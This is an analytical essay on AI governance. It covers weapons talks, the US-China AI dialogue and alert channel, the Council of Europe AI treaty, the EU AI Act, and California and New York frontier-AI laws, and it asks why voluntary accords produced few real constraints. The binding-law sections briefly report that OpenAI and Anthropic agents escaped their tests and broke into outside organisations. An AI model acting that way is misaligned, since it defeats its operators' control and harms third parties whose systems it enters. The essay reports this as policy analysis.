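About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). One diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the resulting agreement was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Russia's opposition weakened it, but supporters got a two-year schedule, and binding rules remain possible.

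The split broadly follows what each side would have to give up. The three named opponents are large arms producers, while many of the supporters do not make advanced autonomous weapons and would lose little if nobody could make them. China's position is more complicated but also fits this pattern: it has previously backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody could stop after launch, that the ban might not cover any weapon an army would want.

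Like the ministers who promised at Seoul to develop proposals on risk thresholds, governments at Geneva promised to work on a limit without agreeing to one. The Seoul promise lapsed partly because nobody had the job of writing the thresholds, but the weapons talks have experts, a deadline and an agreed definition to start from. If the talks fail, it will more likely be because some governments do not want the limit. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block it. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s, but the countries with the most to restrict would probably not join.

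### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

Biden and Xi had earlier agreed, in November 2023, to start government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The new attempt began on 20 September 2026 in Manhattan, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, China's main grievance in this area. Leaving them out probably made a deal both easier to reach and narrower.

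President Trump lowered expectations further on the morning of his Washington summit with Xi. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote about AI, adding that China took the same position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice (Associated Press, in Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded somewhat less opposed to guardrails. At the White House he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and according to the Chinese account of the talks, he proposed that they jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*, 2026). He did not publicly propose a limit on what either country could build, so the two leaders were closer in practice than their language suggests.

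The summit produced two deliverable promises. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

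The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government still used the term "AI" in its own account the next day.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments." Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him and reports that the two sides had agreed only to discuss an incident channel. In both official texts, however, the governments agree to establish one. Greer's remark is fair if he meant restrictions on AI, because the texts contain none.

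### The alert channel

A promise to set up a warning channel calls for a deliverable, while a duty to use the channel would constrain behavior. That duty would be demanding because a government would have to tell its main rival when a model from its own country had, for example, escaped its operators' control or broken into other people's computers. The warning could embarrass a leading company and reveal what its models can do.

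The governments have not publicly accepted such a duty. Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That leaves each government to decide which incidents are serious and whether to mention them. By 17 November, more than seven weeks after the Washington summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had not given a start date either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

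An American official compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum for the hotline in June 1963, with an annex specifying the equipment and cable route, and the line was working about ten weeks later. It was useful even though neither leader was obliged to call, so an AI channel without a duty to report could be useful too. But the AI channel would need people at both ends who know what to do when a message arrives.

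Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither exchange would require a government to show the other a model. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the agenda also included no commitment to slow AI development.

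### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and again called for AI to stay under human control.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the leaders' summit. But he told an interviewer that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

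This was a change of tone from two months earlier, when Trump had claimed that both countries opposed guardrails. The statement is not yet a promise that anyone could check, because it comes from one leader's interview and does not identify anything that either country would have to do or stop doing. It also lacks the subject and deadline that the Seoul ministers set for themselves.

Three days before the meeting, the American government had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. This was a real restriction and it had costs, including lost sales for American chipmakers, but Washington imposed it on a rival without asking for its agreement. Governments are evidently willing to accept the costs of AI restrictions when they expect to gain an advantage.

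Stanford University's AI100 project, which reports every few years on AI's effects on society, assessed the diplomacy that month. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the project concluded that the declarations since 2023 have neither legal force nor normative effect, and that rules on AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. The claim about normative effect goes slightly too far. In 2024 Biden and Xi endorsed human control over one decision, and in 2026 Bessent and Xi were both applying the principle to AI in general, even though Biden's successor rejects much of his AI policy. A norm may be forming, though "human control" is vague enough that neither government has had to change anything to support it.

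The two governments may have held the dialogue's promised November exchange in Shenzhen, if a conversation between their leaders counts. The wording of the promise is loose enough to allow that, although Bessent had described something more technical. The alert channel had no deadline, so it is too early to say that it has lapsed.

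## Binding law as a comparison

Almost none of the promises discussed so far had legal force. One treaty, one EU regulation and two American state laws on the same subject are binding, but they restrict companies less than one might expect from their legal status. This suggests that the lack of legal force is not the main reason so few of the promises restrict anyone.

### A treaty with light duties

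The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Governments that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. They must also provide legal remedies, manage risks, and report to each other on what they have done.

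The Convention's article on risk comes closest to a restriction. It requires each government to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, so a government can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The Convention sets no threshold for frontier models and no penalties.

It also has wide exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

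Each government can either apply the Convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU also chose the first, but it will meet the obligations through its own AI Act, so its membership probably adds few new requirements for companies in Europe.

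By October 2026, the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had signed the Convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in May of that year. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification did not count toward those three. The Convention still needed at least four more ratifications and could not enter into force before 2027.

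This delay is not unusual. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. But it means that the first binding treaty on AI has not yet taken legal effect.

### The Seoul promises in statute

The EU's AI Act goes further by putting extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists these duties as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing the risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity.

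The EU AI Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a code of practice from 2025 fills in the detail. Like the accords, the code is voluntary, but companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

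The table compares these laws with what companies and ministers promised at Seoul.

| Seoul promise | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Code signatories give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk | Required | Required |
| Follow the framework | Required of code signatories; other providers must still reduce systemic risks | Required | Required |
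| Set thresholds | Each code signatory sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Work toward sharing information | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Develop shared thresholds (the ministers' promise) | None | None | None |
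| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Code signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable | No such rule, unless the company's own framework has one | No such rule, unless the company's own framework has one |

Incident reporting is the only duty that clearly goes beyond what companies agreed to at Seoul. The Hiroshima code had called on developers to work towards it, but set no deadline and did not define an incident.

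Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That would have been reportable as a loss of control only if someone had been hurt. It might still have qualified under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

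SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition only determines which dangers a framework has to cover. It does not supply the shared threshold that ministers never wrote, because the law does not specify how likely such an event must be before the risk is too high, and a company may release a model that poses the risk as long as it follows its own framework.

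### Making a company keep its own rules

The duty to follow a framework changes more than the duty to publish one, because the largest developers had already published theirs. When xAI released a coding model in 2025 that exceeded the dishonesty limit in its framework, critics could only complain. In California, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. So if a company's framework includes a condition for halting, that condition has some legal force, even though the law itself never requires a halt.

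This gives companies a reason to write fewer or vaguer conditions of this kind. A company may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with these duties.

Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, which took effect in January 2026. In February, OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous about when safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. Before the law, a company could settle such a question by announcing what it had meant, but now a court might have to decide it if the attorney general sued.

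### The restrictions that lawmakers removed

Legislators in both states had tried to block the release of dangerous models. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have created a state board to oversee developers and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations.

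Lawmakers then weakened SB 53 as it went through the legislature. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls it "very light-touch" and lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

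New York's bill was weakened in much the same way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The March 2026 amendments aligned the Act with California's law and removed the ban on risky deployments.

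Hochul's objection had some merit, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge when nobody has agreed how much risk is reasonable. The missing Seoul thresholds would have helped. But lawmakers could have answered the objection by making the ban more specific instead of removing it.

New York kept one way to tighten the rules later by giving its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write regulations under the Act. California's legislature considered letting the attorney general adjust which companies its law covers, but settled for an annual report with recommendations.

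Both laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but SB 53's own terms say it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

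### Enforcement in the EU

The EU is the main exception, because its regulator can stop a model from being sold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, several hundred times the Californian maximum for one violation.

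These powers also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The Commission asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, when refusing still carried no fine. The British institute still depends on companies' consent, so if the White House again asked American companies to keep a model from foreign testers, those that complied would risk a fine only in the EU.

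The Commission began by requesting information from AI companies. By late August it had sent requests to more than 30 of them in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was also adding 38 staff, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On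 9 October the Act's panel of 60 independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control of models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. That is not slow for a regulator using a new law, particularly as the rules for conducting evaluations and fine proceedings only took effect on 10 August.

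The Commission's harder problem is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. If they are right, the strongest law on frontier AI does not cover the best-known cases so far of AI agents escaping their developers' control. The Seoul Commitments are unenforceable but broader in this respect, because the companies promised not to "develop or deploy" a model that was too dangerous.

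Enforcement could also be costly for the EU. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The Commission might therefore hesitate to use its full powers against two more American companies, though it has continued to question them.

### Whether law replaced the accords or grew out of them

These laws can be read as a response to the accords' failure or as a way of making the accords' content compulsory, and a passage in SB 53 supports both readings. The California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

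Legislators required large developers to do what the more careful ones had been doing, and added penalties. They did not design a different system to fill the gaps in the Seoul frameworks.

Whether the accords deserve the credit is less clear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks predate the Seoul summit, and SB 1047 already required a written safety protocol when its sponsor introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit. EU negotiators had agreed on the main rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. This suggests that the laws would have required something like a safety framework even without the Seoul Commitments. The commitments probably had more influence on the EU's code, since its drafters started work after the summit and gave it a similar structure of frameworks, thresholds and safeguards.

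The Seoul summit may have helped most by making the laws easier to pass. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks around the summit's deadline, so by the time California legislated, most of the companies likely to be covered had one. A duty to publish a framework would add little to what they were already doing, and they had less reason to fight it than a duty to accept audits or to halt.

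This partly supports the view that voluntary promises lead to stricter rules. Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2024, but California can now fine a company for failing to do it. The promise not to deploy has made much less progress toward becoming law. Two state legislatures passed versions of it, but one governor vetoed the bill and the other had the provision removed. In the EU, the promise appears mainly in a voluntary code, under which each company judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable unless the Commission intervenes.

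## What the cases share, and whether low cost explains it

Twenty promises from the accords of 2023 and 2024 are specific enough to compare, and all of them are at least two years old. Most have no deadline, either because nobody set one or because the signatories promised to behave in a certain way indefinitely.

| Promise | Type | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an expert commission on military AI (The Hague, February 2023) | Deliverable | No date | Kept |
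| Report publicly on models (White House, July 2023) | Deliverable | No date | Partly kept |
| Label AI-made audio and images (White House) | Constraint | No date | Kept |
| Test models by attacking them, partly with outside experts (White House) | Constraint | Before each release | Partly kept |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies (White House) | Constraint | No date | Partly kept |
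| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Constraint | No date | Partly kept |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Constraint | No date | Ungraded |
| Develop proposals for monitoring tools (Hiroshima code, October 2023) | Deliverable | No date | Kept |
| Meet again (Bletchley, November 2023) | Deliverable | 2024 | Kept |
| Publish a report on the state of the science (Bletchley) | Deliverable | May 2024 | Kept |
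| Set up a permanent British safety institute (Bletchley) | Deliverable | No date | Kept |
| Let governments test new models before release (Bletchley) | Constraint | Next models, expected in 2024 | Partly kept |
| Start American–Chinese talks on AI (Biden and Xi, November 2023) | Deliverable | No date | Partly kept |
| Review, test and supervise military AI (Political Declaration, November 2023) | Constraint | No date | Ungraded |
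| Form a network of safety institutes (Seoul, May 2024) | Deliverable | No date | Kept |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, companies) | Deliverable | February 2025 | Partly kept |
| Set risk thresholds and explain them (Seoul, companies) | Deliverable | February 2025 | Partly kept |
| Not develop or deploy models whose risks stay above the thresholds (Seoul, companies) | Constraint | No date | Partly kept |
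| Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds (Seoul, ministers) | Constraint (borderline) | February 2025 | Lapsed |
| Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (Biden and Xi, November 2024) | Constraint | No date | Kept, as far as outsiders know |

Some of these grades are debatable. Biden and Xi agreed only to start talks, and their officials met once, so a lenient reader could count that promise as kept. The signatories may also have kept the two ungraded promises, but companies disclose little about how they protect their model weights, and armed forces publish only what they choose about their AI systems.

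Two White House commitments, on research into risks to society and on helping with society's greatest challenges, are missing because they are neither deliverables nor constraints in the sense used here. Promises made since January 2025 are also missing, such as the Paris summit's observatories and the alert channel between Washington and Beijing. National codes are missing too, including the voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies that the 2026 scientific report mentions, according to China Daily.

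The result depends heavily on how one counts the nine promises that signatories partly kept:

| Treatment of "partly kept" | Deliverable promises | Behavioral constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 kept, 0 lapsed | 2 kept, 1 lapsed |
| Counted as kept | 10 kept, 0 lapsed | 7 kept, 1 lapsed |
| Counted as lapsed | 6 kept, 4 lapsed | 2 kept, 6 lapsed |

Signatories kept deliverables and constraints at nearly the same rate on the lenient count, but on the strict count they kept 60% of the deliverables and 25% of the constraints. So constraints were usually weakened, and only one lapsed outright.

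The ministers' promise on shared thresholds is the only one not kept under the lenient count, and it is also the hardest to classify as a deliverable or a constraint. If it counts as a deliverable, the pattern reverses under the lenient count, with ten of eleven deliverables kept and all seven constraints. Under the strict count, deliverables still do better, with six of eleven kept compared with two of seven constraints.

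Even the strict count is weak statistical evidence. If the eight "kept" grades were assigned at random among the eighteen graded promises, the ten deliverables would get six or more of them about one time in six. That calculation also treats the promises as independent, which they are not. Fifteen of the twenty come from the White House announcement and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Many of the same companies signed at both the White House and Seoul, and the scores for all six White House promises in the table come from one study.

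### Who had to act, and what outsiders can see

The type of promise may matter less than how many signatories had to act. For each of the six deliverables that signatories kept, one government or organisation could do most of the work. Britain commissioned the scientific report, for example, and the OECD hosts the monitoring scheme. The four deliverables they partly kept required every company to write its own documents, or two rival governments to keep talking. Most of the constraints also required each signatory to act separately, and when sixteen companies must each do something, they are likely to keep the promise only partly, whatever the task.

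A fairer comparison includes only the promises that each company had to keep for itself, and on these, companies still mostly did less to meet constraints than to meet reporting commitments. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published a framework and eight set thresholds, but only six wrote down conditions for halting both development and deployment. The White House companies scored higher on average for public reporting than for any constraint except labelling.

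The type of promise did not always predict whether companies would keep it. Four of the Seoul signatories had still published no framework ten months after the deadline, although the Seoul Commitments did not require a long one. OpenAI and Anthropic at first gave the British institute no early access, but later let government testers examine unreleased versions of their systems.

The pattern could also partly reflect what outsiders can observe. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but if a company delays a model for a month because of a test result, often only its staff know. This hides both kept and broken constraints, so it is not obvious which way it biases the count. The two ungraded promises, both constraints, give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the signatories kept both, the strict score for constraints would rise from two of eight to four of ten, which is still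 below six of ten.

Time also affects deliverables and constraints differently. A promise to publish a report is kept for good once the report is out, but a company can break a promise of access at any later release, so fewer constraints will have a perfect record the longer they are tracked. On the other hand, leaving out the newest promises probably makes the record on deliverables look better than it is. Many of the promises made since January 2025 are deliverables, and if some are never delivered, the gap between the two types will narrow.

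The public record may improve. Partnership on AI (2026) announced in July that it was building a "Global AI Progress Hub", which will begin to track what follows from the summits and should open to the public in spring 2027. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof". Organisations will document their own actions on the hub, however, so it may record what they publish more fully than what they refrain from doing. Partnership on AI has also announced an annual independent assessment of the data, which could correct some of this imbalance.

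### Easy promises and hard ones

Political scientists argued about a similar record in the 1990s. Several scholars had noticed that governments mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance rates could not support this conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to make.

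They compare governments to school orchestras. A school board member who thinks rehearsals waste money counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds about as few mistakes in both and concludes that she was right. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music, so she can't learn much from the count unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

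For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, or how far a treaty requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They argue that deep promises need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

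Downs and colleagues draw their historical examples largely from arms control. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. The second required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues admit that some later treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They are unsure how much credit these treaties deserve, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons was collapsing.

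*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) tested the idea on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74. This does not prove that enforcement made deep cooperation possible, since negotiators may include penalties only when a treaty requires a lot, and Downs calls his measure of depth crude. Still, the finding suggests that compliance with undemanding promises is a poor guide to compliance with demanding ones.

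### When the words or the means are lacking

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, belong to the school that Downs and colleagues criticise. They doubt that anyone can measure a general rate of compliance, and ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The same objection applies to the twenty promises above, where an agreement to meet again is given the same weight as an agreement not to release a dangerous model.

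Chayes and Chayes assume instead that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. When a government falls short, they think the cause is usually ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to comply, or the time that the required changes take. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much of the main chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise, so reporting is easy only for governments with the staff and data to do it.

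Ambiguity affected the AI accords. British officials described the companies' June 2023 promise in two ways. Sunak said "early or priority access", while the government's AI taskforce, in a statement quoted in *On the UK Summit*, wrote of "early and deeper access". Only Sunak's wording allowed a company to give priority access instead of early access.

Limited capacity may explain why some smaller signatories did badly and why ministers struggled to say how much risk was too much. It is a weaker explanation for Mistral, because the company has signed a European code that requires a safety framework and so can presumably write one.

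Downs replies persuasively that governments partly choose how ambiguous to make a text. At Bletchley the vague wording on testing suited both the companies and the prime minister. In such cases ambiguity and low cost are not rival explanations, because the parties used vague words to make the promise easier to keep. Chayes and Chayes also rely partly on officials' sense that they must obey a treaty because it is law. Most of the AI accords are not law, so this pressure to comply should be weaker.

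### A worked example

Suppose a company keeps a promise whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit is what the company would gain from the action even without an accord, plus what it gains in reputation by keeping its word. The figures here are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Promise | Cost | Gain without an accord | Gain from keeping its word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report it had already planned | 1 | 2 | 2 | Kept, but would have happened anyway |
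| Write a new safety framework | 2 | 1 | 2 | Kept because of the accord |
| Let a government test a model before release | 5 | 6 | 2 | Kept, but would have happened anyway |
| Hold back a profitable model | 20 | 4 | 2 | Broken |

The company keeps three of its four promises, so its compliance rate is 75%, but the accord changed what it did only once. If the negotiators drop the last promise, the rate rises to 100% and the company behaves as before. To get the company to keep that promise, they have to raise the value of keeping its word from 2 to more than 16, for instance with a large penalty for breaking it.

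A costly promise can still be shallow. In this example, testing has the second-highest cost on the list, but the testers find flaws that the company wants to fix anyway. Testing is also fragile. If the company's own government objects, and ignoring the objection would cost the company another 4, the total cost rises to 9, which exceeds the benefit of 8, and the testing stops.

### How well low cost fits the record

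Low cost explains the scientific report and the safety institutes well, if it means that those who could have stopped them had to give up little by allowing them. It also explains most of the exceptions among the constraints. Labelling AI-made images, keeping nuclear decisions under human control and giving government testers access all suited the signatories or required them to give up little. In these cases, how much a promise required the signatory to give up explains more than whether it was a deliverable or a constraint.

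Low cost explains the shared thresholds less well, because a proposal would have cost almost nothing to write. The explanation could still hold if the cost includes being held to the number later. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, since one can always find a hidden cost after a promise has failed. Avoiding this requires estimating the cost before knowing the outcome. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing what a treaty requires with what governments were doing when they signed it, or with the existing trend.

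Only a rough version of that test is possible for the AI accords. When the companies signed at Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so keeping their promise to publish one took little extra work. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft seem to have had more to do but also published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu did not. Having to start from scratch therefore cannot fully explain the failures to publish, although it may have mattered more to smaller companies. The gap between the first White House signatories and the later ones also fits the low-cost explanation, but nobody measured what either group was doing before it signed.

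A promise that takes little work to keep can fail for a simpler reason, which is that no signatory gains enough to do that work itself. Suppose that drafting the thresholds would have taken one government 1 unit of effort and brought each of the 28 signatories a benefit worth 0.2 units. Together they would have gained 5.6 units, but no government would have gained enough to do the drafting alone, and each could hope that another would. The scientific report avoided this problem because Britain valued it enough to pay for most of it.

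### First stage or substitute

Defenders of the summits can accept nearly all of this and still think the accords were worthwhile, because in their view strict rules need agreed science and working institutions first. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, published after the Bletchley summit, the AI governance researcher Robert Trager counted the new safety institutes among the summit's "concrete outcomes", while another Oxford commentator asked why there was "such a reluctance to take any steps towards hard regulation".

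In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues gave the fullest defence of the summits. They credited them with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies, and argued that meeting regularly had turned early discussions into firm commitments. They also said that the EU's code of practice had built on the summits' work. These claims are reasonable, but some of the people who wrote the memo had a stake in them, including Bengio, who chairs the scientific report. The effect on companies' safety teams is also hard to check from outside.

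The ozone agreements are the best-known precedent. As Chayes and Chayes recount, governments and international agencies first met to plan action on the ozone layer in 1977. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations. Its members agreed only to cooperate on research, exchange information and harmonise policies as far as their means allowed. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in their use by 2000. In 1990 governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out by the same date. A convention on air pollution in Europe and North America developed similarly, from a general agreement to cooperate in 1979 to limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

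On this timetable, the AI accords are not obviously late. A little over three years have passed since the Bletchley summit without an agreed limit, compared with two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. But the first limits on air pollution took about six years, and ozone diplomacy began eight years before the Vienna Convention.

Critics dispute what the ozone case shows. According to Downs and colleagues, most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified, and some economists think the treaty mainly recorded reductions that polluters were already willing to make. Downs adds that big American producers had developed substitutes, which gave firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for the treaty. If so, the research and meetings were not enough by themselves, and the limit became acceptable once it no longer cost much.

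For AI, the equivalent of a substitute is a safeguard that lets a company sell a powerful model without the danger. Companies have accepted some of these, such as the classifiers that screen Anthropic's models for requests about weapons. As these safeguards improve, a promise not to release a model costs a company less. Research at the safety institutes could therefore help bring about limits indirectly, even though the institutes cannot impose any. But some dangers may have no such safeguard, and a company would then bear the full cost of not releasing the model.

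The ozone case is also a well-remembered success, so it is weak evidence of how often the approach works. Downs compared fourteen environmental agreements that started with soft obligations and broad membership with seven that started with fewer members and stronger enforcement. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The typical strict agreement was 53% deeper on his scale, and the strict agreements' membership grew by an average of 308%. Twenty-one agreements is a small sample, and governments that form a small, strict group may have cared more about the goal from the start. Downs also notes that a small group works only if its members gain from cooperating without the rest. That is uncertain for AI if the leading developers' governments stay out.

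Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched a much larger set of 696 environmental agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, then examined eight major areas of regional or global policy that had such goals. In five of the eight they found no evidence of costly policy changes towards the goal. They concluded that the goals could have influenced policy in only two areas, ozone and European acid rain, and that even there they mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act. The study concerns goals, so it does not directly test whether scientific reports and institutes lead to limits, but it suggests that ozone and acid rain, the defenders' two favourite examples, are unusual.

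If reports and institutions are a first stage toward behavioral constraints, each round of accords should come closer to setting them. Someone should be responsible for turning the science into proposals, later accords should contain more demanding commitments than earlier ones, and signatories should return to promises they missed. If reports and institutions are instead a substitute, governments will keep producing them while harder subjects drop off the agenda, and will point to the reports and meetings when asked what they are doing about the risks.

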